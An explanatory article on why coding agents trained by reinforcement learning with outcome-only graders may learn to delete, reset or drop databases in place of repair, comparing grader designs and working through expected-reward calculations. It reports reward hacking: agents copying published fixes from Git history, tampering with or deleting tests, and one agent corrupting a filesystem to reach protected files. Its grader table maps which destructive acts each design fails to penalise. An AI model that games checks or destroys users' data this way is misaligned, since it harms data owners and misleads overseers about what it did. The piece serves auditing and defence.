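# Why coding agents graded only on final outcomes can learn to delete, reset and rebuild instead of repair

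## How coding agents are trained in disposable containers and scored

A coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex CLI, uses a language model to work on software by running commands and editing files over many steps. A program called the harness gives the model a task, then runs the model's commands and returns their output until the model issues no more. Developers train these models largely by reinforcement learning. They have a model attempt a task many times, score every attempt, and adjust the model to make what it did in the higher-scoring attempts more likely.

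The attempts take place in containers, isolated copies of a computer system that the trainer creates for one attempt and then throws away. A program called the grader scores each attempt, usually based only on the end result. An agent given a broken database can find the fault and fix it, or it can delete the database and create a new one. If the tests pass either way, both attempts get the same score, and deletion may well be quicker. Whether training pushes agents towards deletion is a separate question from whether that explains the cases in which agents have destroyed people's data, and the two questions need different evidence.

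### One attempt from start to finish

Bug repair is a common training task. Each task starts from a public repository, which contains a project's files and their history. The version-control program Git stores that history as a series of snapshots called commits. Gui (2026) describes the usual method in *Coding or Cheating?*. Developers find a reported bug that was later fixed, set the project back to a commit from before the fix, and keep a set of tests that fail at that commit and pass once the fix is in. In *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025) began with 21,336 such tasks from about 3,400 Python repositories and kept 7,249. They removed, among other tasks, those whose tests gave inconsistent results over 50 runs.

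For each training task, the trainer starts a container from an image, a stored copy of a system with the repository and the software it needs already in place. The agent gets the text of the bug report, then reads files, runs the program, makes an edit and runs it again. Its changes accumulate as it works. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang et al., 2026) describes a platform at the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek where edited files, installed packages and started services all persist from one command to the next. The container's state is everything the agent can change in this way, including databases and the repository's history. The agent is often free to change almost any of it. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang et al., 2026) reports that in Amazon's training service, code from the model runs as root, the account with full administrative rights.

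The attempt ends when the agent submits its work or hits the step limit, the largest number of actions, tokens or minutes it may use. The tests then run, and where they run strongly affects what the grader can detect. Amazon's trainer extracts a patch (the agent's code changes relative to the starting commit), applies it in a second container made from the same image, and tests it there. The training recipe in *Rufus-Air* (2026) instead runs the tests in the sandbox where the agent worked.

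Golubev and colleagues give an attempt a score of 1 if the final patch passes the tests and 0 if it does not, and they do not score any earlier step. They subtract a penalty once an attempt runs past a set number of steps, but the penalty depends only on length, so it is the same whether the agent spent those steps reading code or deleting it.

Finally, the trainer discards the container, so everything the agent kept is lost along with what it deleted. This happens on a large scale. Yan and colleagues count 3.13 million sandboxes for 122 training runs in two weeks of October 2026, and Huang and colleagues report about 3 million a day for a single unit of DeepSeek's platform.

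Containers do not isolate agents perfectly. One DeepSeek agent, trying to get at protected files, corrupted a filesystem's metadata and forced the filesystem to shut down. Another searched for text from the root directory downwards and crashed the kernel, the core of the operating system, which containers on one machine share. This damage affected the people who run the machines, but a score computed from test results does not reflect it.

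### Why a program gives the score, and why it covers only the outcome

For reinforcement learning, Golubev and colleagues run ten attempts, or rollouts, at each task and compare each score with the average of the ten. If three pass, the average is 0.3, so a passing rollout scores 0.7 above it and a failing one 0.3 below. This difference, after some rescaling, is the rollout's advantage, and training strengthens or weakens the model's actions in proportion to it. Every command in a rollout gets the same advantage, so training on a passing rollout also strengthens commands that contributed nothing or did harm that the tests didn't detect. If all ten rollouts pass or all ten fail, their scores are identical and the group isn't used for training.

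This kind of method needs a huge number of scores, which is the main reason laboratories leave the scoring to programs. Gui says training on such environments scales because it needs no human judgment. Each attempt at Amazon uses at least one container for the work and another for the grading, so the 3.13 million containers probably represent more than a million attempts. At one minute each, a person would need over 16,000 hours, or about eight years of full-time work, to read a million attempts from just two weeks of training. Machine grading is also cheap. Yan and colleagues estimate that their sandboxes, including those for grading, cost between 1.7% and 4.0% as much as the graphics processors that do the training.

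Outcome scoring can be wrong. When Yan and colleagues ran 500 known-good fixes under different conditions, such as with and without network access, 15 got inconsistent verdicts. On two tasks an empty patch passed, so an agent could have scored 1 by doing nothing.

The usual practice is outcome-only grading, which scores the end result of an attempt and ignores the actions that led to it. The reason is more practical than principled. A fault can have many legitimate fixes, and an agent can reach each of them in many ways. A program can easily check whether a test passes, but it is much harder to write a rule for whether deleting a particular folder along the way was sensible, since that depends on what was in the folder and who needed it. Huang and colleagues, who found agents searching for leaked answers, concede that checks on the final output cannot reliably establish whether an agent solved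 a task as intended.

### Four destructive acts and what survives them

Most of the destructive commands are everyday ones. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) warns that a harmless-sounding request like "clean the folder" or "reset the branch" can hide a dangerous operation, and its examples include `rm -rf`, `git clean -xfd` and `git reset --hard`.

`rm` deletes files without moving them to a recycle bin. With `-r` it also deletes directories and everything inside them, and with `-f` it never asks for confirmation. GNU's *rm(1)* manual page says that someone with sufficient expertise or time might recover some of the contents. In practice, getting the files back requires a backup, or a copy of the repository somewhere the command did not reach. If the deleted folder contained the project's hidden `.git` directory, the local history is lost too.

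**Resetting the repository.** `git reset --hard` moves the current branch to a chosen commit and overwrites the working files to match. This discards edits to tracked files and deletes any untracked files that are in the way. `git clean` removes the remaining untracked files, and with the `-x` option it also removes files that Git is set to ignore. Ignored files are often build products, but they can also be local settings that exist nowhere else.

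Whether work survives a reset depends almost entirely on whether someone had committed it. Commits that a reset leaves behind stay in Git's store, and the Git handbook chapter *Maintenance and Data Recovery* shows how to find them through the reflog, a record of where the branch has been. Even if the reflog is gone, a consistency check (`git fsck --full`) can list the orphaned commits until routine clean-up removes them after a few months. According to Git's *Reset Demystified*, a hard reset is one of very few cases in which Git destroys data, and a file version that nobody had committed can't be recovered afterwards.

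Yan and colleagues found that `git reset` and `git clean` do not restore the whole environment, because Git does not control installed packages, home directories or running processes. An agent that resets to "start clean" may therefore lose someone else's edits without removing the fault.

**Dropping and recreating a database.** In the database system PostgreSQL, `DROP DATABASE` removes the database's catalog entry and deletes the directory that holds its data. PostgreSQL's *DROP DATABASE* reference page states that the command cannot be undone. It also cannot run inside a transaction block, which lets a user try a group of changes and roll them back. Recreating the database restores its name and, if the project keeps scripts for them, the empty tables. The rows can be restored only from a backup. Losing them hardly matters in a training container, because a script probably generated them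 and can do so again.

**Deleting or skipping a test.** The agent removes the test file, or marks the failing test so that the test runner skips it. This loses the least data of the four, since one Git command can restore a committed test. But the fault is still in the program, the test that detected it no longer runs, and someone has to notice that the test is missing before it can be restored.

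None of these acts is wrong in itself, and a good engineer sometimes has to delete things. The Git manual recommends `git clean`, possibly with a reset, to get a pristine directory for testing a clean build. The behaviour to look for is the destructive shortcut, in which an agent may use the same command to remove or overwrite state, or the check itself, and so pass without repairing the fault.

| Act | A sound use | The same act in place of repair |
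|---|---|---|
| `rm -rf` | Clearing a stale build folder that no longer matches the source | Deleting a data folder because one corrupt file in it stops the program from starting |
| `git reset --hard` with `git clean` | Testing whether the project builds from a fresh copy | Discarding a user's half-finished edits because they conflict with the agent's own |
| Dropping and recreating a database | Refreshing a scratch database that a script fills | Dropping a database because an update fails on some of its existing rows |
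| Deleting or skipping a test | Removing the test for a feature the project has retired | Removing the test that exposes the fault |

A search for the commands alone will therefore find a lot of routine cleanup. The second and third columns differ only in what existed beforehand and why the agent removed it.

### Fooling the grader, and losing what it never measured

Reward hacking means earning reward in a way the task's designers did not intend. Gui points out that training reinforces such behaviour just as it reinforces a real solution, because both receive the same score. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a developer's report on its own model, describes the result as scores rising without any improvement on the task.

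In the cases that developers describe in most detail, agents copied existing code. MiMo's agents downloaded project files that already contained the fix. In *Maco-RL* (2026), a model used Git's history to retrieve the published repair for a fault in the web framework Django, and another time copied working code from a leftover build folder. Agents have also attacked the tests. Gui lists modifying or deleting tests among the known hacks, and an early agent at Amazon bypassed them with a `conftest.py`, a configuration file that Python's pytest tool loads automatically. These accounts rarely mention wiped folders or dropped databases, which may be because such cases are rare or because they do not look like cheating and, in one sense, are not cheating.

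Suppose an agent has to get a web shop's software to start. At startup, the software runs a script that updates the database's structure, but the script fails because some old orders have no customer number. The agent could repair the data by correcting those rows or setting them aside. Instead, it drops the database, creates a new one and runs the script on empty tables. The grader then starts the software in the agent's container and runs the tests, which insert their own sample orders and all pass.

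The software does start, and the tests ran as designed. The old orders are gone, but no test checked for them. If the agent had deleted the failing test instead, the pass would have been false because the fault would still be there. The two acts need different remedies. *Maco-RL* isolates and restores protected test files so that an agent's changes to them cannot affect the score. This prevents an agent from passing by deleting a protected test, but it doesn't prevent one from passing by dropping the database, which leaves the test files unchanged.

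It is debatable whether dropping the database counts as reward hacking. The orders were invented, the trainer was about to delete them anyway, and dropping the database was a correct and fairly efficient answer to the problem as set. It causes harm only if the model carries the habit to a machine where the orders are real. A single act can also cause an unmeasured loss and remove part of the check. A hard reset does both if it discards a user's uncommitted edits and those edits include a new failing test.

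A training environment can reward destruction even if its grader is tamper-proof and its task writers had good intentions. An auditor can check for this by comparing the scores of two attempts that start from the same broken state, one that repairs it and one that wipes it and rebuilds.

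## What each kind of grader sees and what it misses

The first step in auditing a training environment is to list which files and databases the grader reads, in which copy of the system, and after what clean-up. An agent can destroy anything not on that list without affecting its score.

Most graders follow one of four designs. In-place testing runs the project's tests in the container as the agent left it. A restored-test grader uses the same container but first restores its own copy of the tests. Fresh replay applies only the agent's code changes to a clean copy of the project and runs the tests there. State comparison checks the whole final state against an expected one.

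The table shows how each destructive act affects the score under each grader design. An act is rewarded if it can turn a failing attempt into a passing one, punished if it can turn a passing attempt into a failing one, and ignored if the score would be the same without it. The entries assume that the act removes whatever made the tests fail but nothing the tests need.

| Act | In-place testing | Restored tests | Fresh replay | State comparison |
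|---|---|---|---|---|
| `rm -rf` on a data folder | Paid | Paid | Ignored | Punished |
| `git reset --hard` with `git clean` | Paid | Paid | Ignored | Punished |
| Dropping and recreating a database | Paid | Paid | Ignored, unless the patch does it | Punished, unless the same rows return |
| Deleting or skipping a test | Paid | Ignored | Ignored | Punished |

### Tests in the agent's own container

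With in-place testing, the grader runs the project's test command when the attempt ends and converts the result into a 1 or a 0. That result depends on the source code, the test files, the database, the installed packages and any process still running, all in the condition the agent left them. Each of the four acts can pay:

- Deleting or skipping the failing test leaves the test command with nothing that fails. This stops working if the grader looks for each test by name and counts a missing or skipped one as a failure.
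- `rm -rf` pays when a corrupt file in a data folder stops the program from starting and the program creates a new, empty folder the next time it runs.
- A hard reset pays when somebody's half-finished edits break the build. It also discards the agent's own uncommitted edits, so the agent has to reset first and do its other work afterwards.
- Dropping the database pays in the web-shop example, where the update script succeeds on empty tables.

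The usual fix is to keep the tests out of the agent's reach. Harbor, a framework for evaluating and training agents in containers, does this by default. According to Harbor's *Task Structure* page, the task's author writes an instruction, a container definition and a folder of tests. The agent works in a container without that folder. When the agent finishes, Harbor copies the folder into the same container and runs a script from it that writes a number, typically 1 or 0, to a reward file. According to Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the TRL training library runs this check once after each rollout and uses the number as the reward. Version 4.0 of the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench also runs on Harbor.

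Other trainers protect more than the tests. The system in *LEGO-RL* (2026) mounts its grading tools read-only and hides the repository's history while the agent works, then restores the history if the tests need it.

Deleting a test doesn't help the agent here, because the grader adds its own copy after the agent has stopped. The table says "ignored" rather than "punished" because the deletion itself doesn't lower the score. An agent that deletes the test still passes if it repairs the fault and fails if it doesn't. Consistent with this, *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) reports that in training environments the team had already hardened, attempts that tampered with tests passed less often than the average attempt. This is only a correlation, since agents may tamper more on tasks they are already failing.

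The other three acts earn the same reward as before, because the grader restores only the tests. It also cannot restore a test it never had, such as one the user had not yet committed.

### Fresh replay

A stricter trainer grades the work outside the agent's sandbox. Harbor (2026) added this option in May. The task's author lists the files to copy out of the agent's sandbox, and the tests run in a second sandbox that receives only those files. Harbor describes the separation as an extra security boundary, but notes that the tests can no longer check the full state of the agent's sandbox, such as running processes. Prime Intellect, whose training tools run Harbor tasks, caps the copied files at 32 MiB per attempt by default. An auditor can tell what the grader reads from the list of copied files. If the list doesn't include a database export, the score can't depend on what happened to the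 database.

In repository tasks, the agent's code changes are usually all that gets across. Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *One to More, More to One*, give a full account of such a protocol. Their paper, from Alibaba, is mainly about training separate models on different categories of software task and then merging what they learned. They adopted the protocol after auditing pilot runs without restrictions, in which agents searched the repository's history for later commits, connected to the original project and looked up the published fix online. It works as follows:

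1. Before the attempt, the trainer resets the repository to the starting commit. It removes links to the original project, all other branches and later tags, clears the reflog and deletes every stored object that nothing refers to any more. If this cleaning fails, the attempt is void.
2. The agent works for at most 150 actions or 9,600 seconds. The tests that will decide its score are not in the container.
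3. The grader extracts the agent's source changes as a patch and strips out unsupported binary changes and files that the image itself is known to produce.
4. It starts a fresh sandbox from the same image, resets the project to the starting commit and applies only the patch.
5. It adds the held-out tests and runs them.
6. A separate scan goes through everything the agent did, looking for searches for the original repository, downloads of code or patches from it, and access to the exact commit that contains the fix. A confirmed case scores zero.

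The reward can be written as a function of the patch *p* alone:

r(p) = 1 if *p* applies, the tests for the requested fix pass, and the tests that passed before still pass; otherwise r(p) = 0.

Two attempts that end in the same patch therefore get the same score, whatever else happened in their containers, unless the scan catches one of them copying the answer. This makes the score hard to fake, because edits to visible tests, altered packages and leftover processes all stay in a container that the grader never uses. Wiped folders and dropped databases stay there too, so destroying them doesn't lower the score. The scan does check the agent's commands, but only for signs of copying an answer, so it doesn't flag `rm -rf`. Zhao and colleagues note that the controls can't rule out a fix the model memorised in earlier training, or every weakness in the tests.

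The entries in the fresh-replay column follow from the formula, with some exceptions that an auditor should know about.

The patch leaves out any data folder that Git doesn't track. The clean copy either never held the folder or still has its own version from the image. If it has the folder, the corrupt file is there too, and an unrepaired program fails on it again. But if the agent deletes a tracked source file, the patch records the deletion and the replay repeats it, so tests that need the file will fail.

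Under this protocol, a hard reset can discard only the agent's own work, because the cleaning in step 1 leaves no unfinished edits and no other branches. An agent trained only in repositories like these therefore never encounters one where a reset destroys someone else's work. If a task does include a user's unfinished edits, the result depends on how the trainer extracts the patch. If the grader takes all differences from the starting commit, the patch includes any user edits the agent preserves along with the agent's own. When the user's edits break the tests, discarding them improves the agent's grade.

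The database isn't in the patch either, so dropping it from the command line has no direct effect on the score. But an agent can put the deletion in the patch. For example, it could change the web shop's update script to delete the orders table and create an empty one. Because this is an ordinary code change, the replay applies it. The script now runs without an error, and tests that insert their own orders pass. Fresh replay then rewards the deletion, just as in-place testing does. Putting the deletion in the patch is also worse than running it from the command line, because anyone who later installs the patch will run the deletion on their own data.

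Deleting a test achieves nothing, since the grader adds its own tests in step 5.

### Why an agent may still gain from destruction under fresh replay

Although only the patch counts, an agent can still have a reason to wipe things, because it usually needs to run tests in its own container to write a good patch.

Suppose the agent has nearly finished a proper repair of the update script, but an earlier version of the script stopped halfway and left some tables in the local database changed and others not. Until the agent fixes the database, its local tests fail for reasons unrelated to the patch. It can work out which changes went through and reverse them, which may take a dozen commands, or it can drop the database and rebuild it in one or two. Either way, it can then run the tests and fix the remaining mistake in its patch. The patch is a real repair, and it passes in the clean copy. But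 the rollout that dropped the database had more of its 150 actions left to work on the patch, and when it passes, training reinforces the drop along with everything else in the rollout.

*SWE-Master* (2026) describes training with a reward that also depends on whether the submitted patch passes. Early in training, the model sometimes kept writing and changing unit tests without ever submitting. Those attempts scored zero even when the model had made progress, and training eventually collapsed. The developers fixed this by forcing a submission. *VerlTool* (2025) similarly gives a reward only if the agent ends the attempt normally and all tests pass. Neither case involves destruction, but both show that an agent stuck in its own test runs can lose the whole reward, so it benefits from a quick way of getting those runs to work.

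### Comparing the whole final state

Graders that compare states come mostly from benchmarks for office and customer-service agents. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, had agents handle requests from simulated customers of a shop and an airline. The shop's database held 500 users, 50 products and 1,000 orders. For each task, an annotator recorded the correct changes, and the grader compared the final database with the one those changes produce. The reward is a product of two checks,

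r = r_action × r_output,

where r_action is 1 only if the two databases are identical, and r_output is 1 only if the agent's replies contain the required information. In one task a customer wants to return a water bottle. The agent passes only if that return is the single change to the database. If it also cancelled one of the other 999 orders, it would score zero, although no one had written a test for that order.

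This works only if each task has exactly one correct end state, which takes a lot of care. Yao and colleagues worded the customers' instructions so that only one outcome was possible, and ran each shop task more than 40 times to find ambiguities. Their agents also had far less power than a coding agent, because they could change the shop's data only through seven fixed functions, none of which drops a database. The benchmark is good evidence that the comparison is practical, but it didn't test agents that could wipe everything.

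AppWorld, which Trivedi and colleagues published in the same year, is closer to coding because its agents write programs that operate nine simulated apps through 457 functions. *When Interfaces Speak* (2026) reports that AppWorld's 750 tasks use tests on the final state, some to check whether the agent completed the task and some to check for unintended changes. Such tests can accept several correct end states, so they suit software better than tests that require one exact result.

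Both benchmarks have successors. τ²-bench added a telecom domain, and *τ³-Bench* added a banking one. Sierra, the company behind the series, still measures success in the banking tasks by whether the agent updated the database correctly. But not all the successors compare whole states. *When Should an Agent Refresh?* (2026) examines the scoring rules of two τ²-bench releases and reports that the telecom tasks use assertions about the environment, in some cases along with required actions. An assertion checks only the condition its author thought of, so it misses damage elsewhere. The Thinkingbox benchmark, in *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), compares whole states in all 507 of its cases and detects duplicate records and changes to unrelated objects.

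Trainers use the method too. *RC-GRPO* (2026) trains agents that call tools, and one part of its reward is 1 if the final state equals the correct state and 0 otherwise.

Checking part of the final state is much more common than checking all of it, and the two are easy to confuse. In *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026), the graders check that the requested record exists at the end, "not that nothing else changed". To see what this missed, the researchers went through every request that changed data in more than 5,800 attempts, and found that changes the task hadn't asked for were rare. Agents therefore don't necessarily exploit what a grader fails to check. However, the tasks were short and ran on a single platform, and the researchers expect side effects to matter more in harder settings.

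Every entry in the table's state-comparison column is "punished", on the assumption that the comparison covers everything: the data folder, the unfinished edits, the database rows and the test files. The benchmarks above compare only application data, so none of them would detect a hard reset. Extending the comparison to a whole coding container is difficult because logs, caches and timestamps differ between any two attempts. A fault can also have many correct fixes, so there is no single expected version of the source code. Specifying an expected state is much easier for things the task gives the agent no reason to touch, such as last year's orders or another person's branch.

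### What a comparison of states still misses

Even a complete comparison reads only the end of the story. *Agent-Diff* (2026) gives the calculation explicitly. Its grader takes a snapshot of every table before and after the attempt and computes

Deletes = T_before \ T_after,

meaning the rows that the first snapshot has and the second lacks. If an agent deletes a row and later inserts an identical one, the row appears in both snapshots and the set is empty. The same holds for a million rows. An agent that exports the shop's orders, drops the database, rebuilds it and loads the export back in gets the same score as one that never removed anything.

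Whether that matters depends on where the restored rows come from. If they come from a good export, the agent took a risk that happened to do no harm. On a live system, the shop would have been down until the restore finished, and orders placed after the export would be missing. It is more worrying when the container still holds the script that generated its data, because the agent can drop the database without an export and rerun the script to get identical rows. The grader gives this method full marks, but it would lose everything in a real shop, where no script can regenerate customers' past orders.

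The final state also doesn't show whether the agent was allowed to act. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent might return an item without asking the customer to confirm and still earn the full reward. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) cites a study of τ²-bench's airline tasks in which 8 to 17% of the calls that changed data broke company policy even though the final state was correct. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that none of the benchmarks it covers scores whether the agent kept a way to undo what it did, and that a deletion counts as correct if it satisfies the task.

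To detect acts like these, a grader also has to read the agent's actions. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) recommends a separate pass over each attempt for side effects, because nobody can list them all in advance. Language models don't reliably detect them from the transcript. Im had human annotators confirm 11 episodes in which an agent made a forbidden change to the database. One model judge passed at least 10 of them, even when given the policy document. A stronger judge passed 6 without the policy; with it, the judge caught all 11 but also failed most of the correct episodes. A simple rule caught all 11 by comparing whether a change had occurred with whether the task called for one, which had to be specified for each task.

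A more direct method records the destructive commands themselves. The experiment in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) planted marker rows and checked which were still missing after a recovery attempt. It also logged every destructive statement an agent issued, successful or not, so a deletion the agent later reversed would still be on record.

Scoring outcomes is therefore harmless to the extent that the outcome includes what should survive. If the grader checks for the old orders, an agent that drops them loses its reward, so there is no need to forbid the command. If it doesn't check for them, making the grader more secure won't help, as fresh replay shows. Outcome grading still misses an agent that destroys things and puts them back. The size of this gap depends on how much easier it is to restore things in the container than in real use.

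An auditor can measure how much a grader covers. Before their experiment, the researchers who used marker rows damaged each database system on purpose and required their comparison to detect the damage. In a training environment, an auditor can similarly take a passing attempt, remove one thing from the container before grading (a data folder, a table, a user's uncommitted edit), and grade it again. If the score stays at 1, the agent can destroy that thing without lowering its score.

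## When destroying and rebuilding earns more than repairing

Even when destroying something doesn't lower an agent's score, the agent gains from it only if it makes a pass more likely, or if it leads to a quicker pass and quicker passes score higher. To compare repairing with rebuilding, an auditor has to estimate how often each route passes and how many steps it needs, and check how much the trainer deducts for steps.

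### Why rebuilding is often shorter

System operators relied on restarting software long before coding agents existed. The bibliography *Automatic Software Repair* (2018) calls restarting an application the simplest repair action. *Microreboot*, by Candea, Kawamoto and colleagues, explains why operators of large internet services like it. They can't leave the service down while they diagnose a fault, so they get it running by any means and look for the cause later. A reboot often works even when nobody knows the cause. It is also easy to automate, and it returns the software to its start state, which is often the state its developers have tested best.

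An agent in a container has much the same reasons. Suppose a search service won't start because one of its 300 index files is corrupt. To repair the index, the agent has to find the bad file and work out what is wrong with it. It can skip both steps by running `rm -rf` on the whole index folder, because the service creates a new index when it next starts.

Agents also often misdiagnose bugs. In *FrogNano*, Kim, Shi and colleagues (2026) analysed a small coding agent's failed attempts on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports. In 69.8% of the failures, the agent never fixed the reported issue. The most common error in that group (38.8%) was targeting the wrong cause or the wrong layer of the program. An agent can avoid this error by wiping and rebuilding the faulty part, as long as it chooses the right part.

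A hard reset replaces an unknown state with a known one. If a half-finished merge has left six files with a mixture of old and new code, the agent can read all six and decide what each should contain, or it can return to the last commit, where the tests ran. The prompt may even supply the command. When Golubev and colleagues collected their first set of example attempts, the prompt mentioned that `git reset --hard` resets all changes in the repository. That was sensible advice because the agent's own edits were presumably the only ones in the container that could be lost.

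An agent can often rebuild a database by following instructions, because many projects include a setup script that creates the database and fills it with sample rows, and their documentation gives the command to run it. The agent has no such instructions for repairing the particular rows that are broken.

If a test fails for three unrelated reasons, an agent needs three repairs to make it pass, but can hide all three faults by deleting the test. Deletion helps only if the grader relies on the agent's copy of the tests, though agents do try it. *LEGO-RL* measured edits to test files at rates between 2.4% and 19.4% before its defences were added.

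Repair is sometimes quicker than rebuilding. If a program can't reach its database because a settings file has the wrong port number, the error message shows the port and a single edit fixes it. Recreating the database would take several commands and leave the wrong port in place. Rebuilding can also be impossible. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) runs its agents' code in sandboxes with restricted network access, and an agent that deletes its installed packages there may be unable to download them again.

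### A failed migration, worked through

The web-shop script that fails at startup is called a migration. It adds a constraint, or rule, that every order must have a customer number. Some of the old orders break this rule. The grader runs its tests in the agent's container and doesn't check that the old orders are still there. All the numbers that follow are illustrative.

To repair the data, the agent reads the error, finds the offending orders, checks how the program uses them, decides what to do with them, corrects them and runs the migration again. It may then hit a second kind of bad row. Repairing takes 25 steps and passes within the step limit 60% of the time. In the other 40% of attempts, the agent misjudges the problem or runs out of steps.

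To rebuild, the agent stops the program, drops the database, creates a new one, runs the migration on empty tables and starts the program. This takes 5 steps and passes 90% of the time. The remaining attempts fail for some other reason, such as a broken setup script.

A pass earns 1 and a failure earns 0, so the expected reward is simply the pass rate:

repair: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6

rebuild: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9

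Rebuilding is ahead by 0.3, and training strengthens whatever the higher-scoring attempts did. The step counts, 25 and 5, don't appear in the calculation at all. They do appear if the trainer applies a discount, a factor below 1 that shrinks the reward with every step. With a discount of 0.99 per step:

repair: 0.6 × 0.99²⁵ ≈ 0.47

rebuild: 0.9 × 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.86

The lead grows from 0.3 to 0.39. For a real task, an auditor can estimate these figures by having an agent take each route repeatedly and recording passes and steps. A handful of runs is too few, because even with 20 runs per route and true pass rates of 60% and 90%, the measured gap has a standard error of about 0.13, compared with a true gap of 0.3.

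### What turns speed into reward

Under the most common scoring, training does not favor a route just because it is faster. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) reports that nearly all training frameworks for language models set the discount to 1, which leaves the final reward the same however long the attempt took. Zarov and colleagues point out that an objective that ignores elapsed time does not favor the quicker of two ways of working that earn the same return. Only the pass rate matters, unless the trainer adds something that makes faster attempts earn more reward.

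The table applies several scoring rules to the migration. The middle column shows results for a hypothetical, much better agent whose repairs always pass but still take 25 steps. The penalty rows use a formula from Golubev and colleagues, who subtract (steps − 10) / (limit − 10) from the score of any attempt that reaches 10 steps. They set the limit at 40 steps in the first stage of training and 80 in the second. The figures assume that failed repairs also take 25 steps.

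| Scoring rule | Repair, passes 60% | Repair, always passes | Rebuild, passes 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail only | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Discount of 0.99 per step | 0.47 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Discount of 0.95 per step | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.70 |
| Length penalty, limit of 40 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Length penalty, limit of 80 | 0.39 | 0.79 | 0.90 |

Flawless repair earns more than rebuilding only under the rule in the first row. Under every other rule, the agent would also have to repair faster for repair to earn more.

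**Step limits and time-outs.** A limit lowers the pass rate by turning slow successes into failures. Zarov and colleagues note that two attempts with the same return before their deadline get the same reward, even if one finishes earlier. So a limit gives an agent that would finish comfortably within it no incentive to work faster. But suppose that, in the migration, another 25 in every 100 repairs would have passed with more time. A longer limit would then raise repair's pass rate from 0.6 to 0.85 and remove most of rebuilding's lead.

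How many attempts hit the turn limit can depend on things unrelated to the task, such as the harness. Kim and colleagues found that about 96% of one small model's attempts reached the limit under an elaborate harness, and it solved 8.3% of tasks. Under a simpler harness, it solved 37.2%. They also halve the reward for a correct attempt that hits a limit, so a late repair earns less even when it works.

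*GEM* (2025) reports that developers have tuned the maximum number of turns to encourage efficient behaviour when training with GRPO, a widely used method that compares each attempt with others at the same task.

**Length penalties** reward speed directly, and how much a careful repair loses depends on their design. Kim and colleagues penalise only successful attempts, so an agent that explores and fails loses nothing for length. A passing attempt of n tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) gets a reward of 1 − α ln(n/N) once n exceeds a threshold N, where α sets the strength of the penalty, so a short pass ranks above a long one. Before considering length, they also drop groups in which every attempt gets the same test result. If all eight attempts at the migration pass, the short ones gain nothing over the long ones.

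The penalty in Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) rises steeply at first and then flattens:

C(x) = ((1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1) / (k(1 − q))

Here x combines tokens, tool calls and turns, and k and q set the shape of the penalty curve. Cursor wants its model to be quick on easy requests and to think longer on hard ones. If, for illustration, k = 1, q = 0.5 and x counts only steps, going from 5 steps to 25 raises the penalty almost three times as much as going from 105 to 125. The curve is steepest in the range where an agent would choose between a short rebuild and a moderately long repair.

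MiniMax (2026), a Chinese laboratory, adds a reward based on how long an attempt takes by the clock relative to a reference time, with the stated aim of getting agents to do things in parallel. Clock time and step counts can favour different routes, because a five-command rebuild that loads a large sample dataset may take longer than 25 quick queries. *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) trains on the rate at which an agent earns reward over time. It counts every run as lasting at least 0.1 seconds, which prevents very short runs from producing unlimited rates. If a trainer divided reward by steps instead, rebuilding the web shop's database would earn 0.18 per step and repairing it would earn 0.024.

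**Discounts** are rare but can be strong. *IterResearch* (2025) uses a discount of 0.995 to steer research agents towards shorter searches, so the third step earns 0.99 in a 5-step success and about 0.92 in a 20-step success. *ProCredit* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found, in experiments on tasks across several apps, that discounting shortened attempts but also made agents fail more hard tasks. With the largest model tested, one method with a default discount of 0.95 completed 57% of the standard test tasks, against 75% for plain GRPO. The paper attributes the shortfall to the discount.

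Some trainers subtract reward when a command fails. This can discourage diagnosis, because an agent investigating a fault usually has to reproduce it. In *Long-Horizon RL Needs Muon* (2026), an error in a designated category lowers the advantage of everything the model wrote in that turn by up to 0.25. If a failed migration counts as such an error, the agent is penalized each time it reruns the migration to see what is still wrong, while `DROP DATABASE` normally succeeds on the first try and avoids the penalty.

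None of these experiments measured whether agents destroyed more, but they do show that trainers reward speed on purpose, usually for good reasons such as saving users' time and reducing the cost of training. Speed pressure can also teach a better method. In *GEM*, a model had to guess a number between 1 and 50, and lower discount factors pushed it towards binary search, the best strategy. The pressure favours the shortest route that passes, which in the guessing game is also the right one. In the web shop, whether the shortest route is right depends on whether anyone needs the orders.

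### The cost missing from the score

Suppose the old orders are valuable with probability q, and losing them costs L, measured in units of one passed task. Repair keeps them. Rebuilding is then worth 0.9 − qL against 0.6 for repair, so it is better only while

qL < 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3.

If L is 100, meaning the loss is as bad as a hundred passed tasks are good, q has to be below 0.3%. At least 997 of every 1,000 databases the agent drops would have to be worthless. If L is 1,000, the threshold falls to 0.03%. L depends on the owner and on whether there is a backup, but the threshold is so low for any serious loss that the exact value of L hardly matters.

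In a throwaway container q is zero, so the inequality holds and the agent's choice is correct. Inspecting the attempt more closely would reveal no mistake. But q was zero in every task, so the agent never had a reason to estimate it.

Operators who reboot servers face the same inequality, and they design their systems to deal with it. Candea and colleagues warn that a reboot can lose data if a program holds the only copy in memory. They can restart parts of an application freely because they first move everything important into databases and other dedicated stores that the restart doesn't touch. A related paper, *End-User Effects of Microreboots in Three-Tiered Internet Systems*, argues that rebooting works partly because it discards corrupted temporary state, but adds the condition "assuming it is safe to try". An agent that drops the shop's database destroys the kind of component that these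 operators protect before they restart anything.

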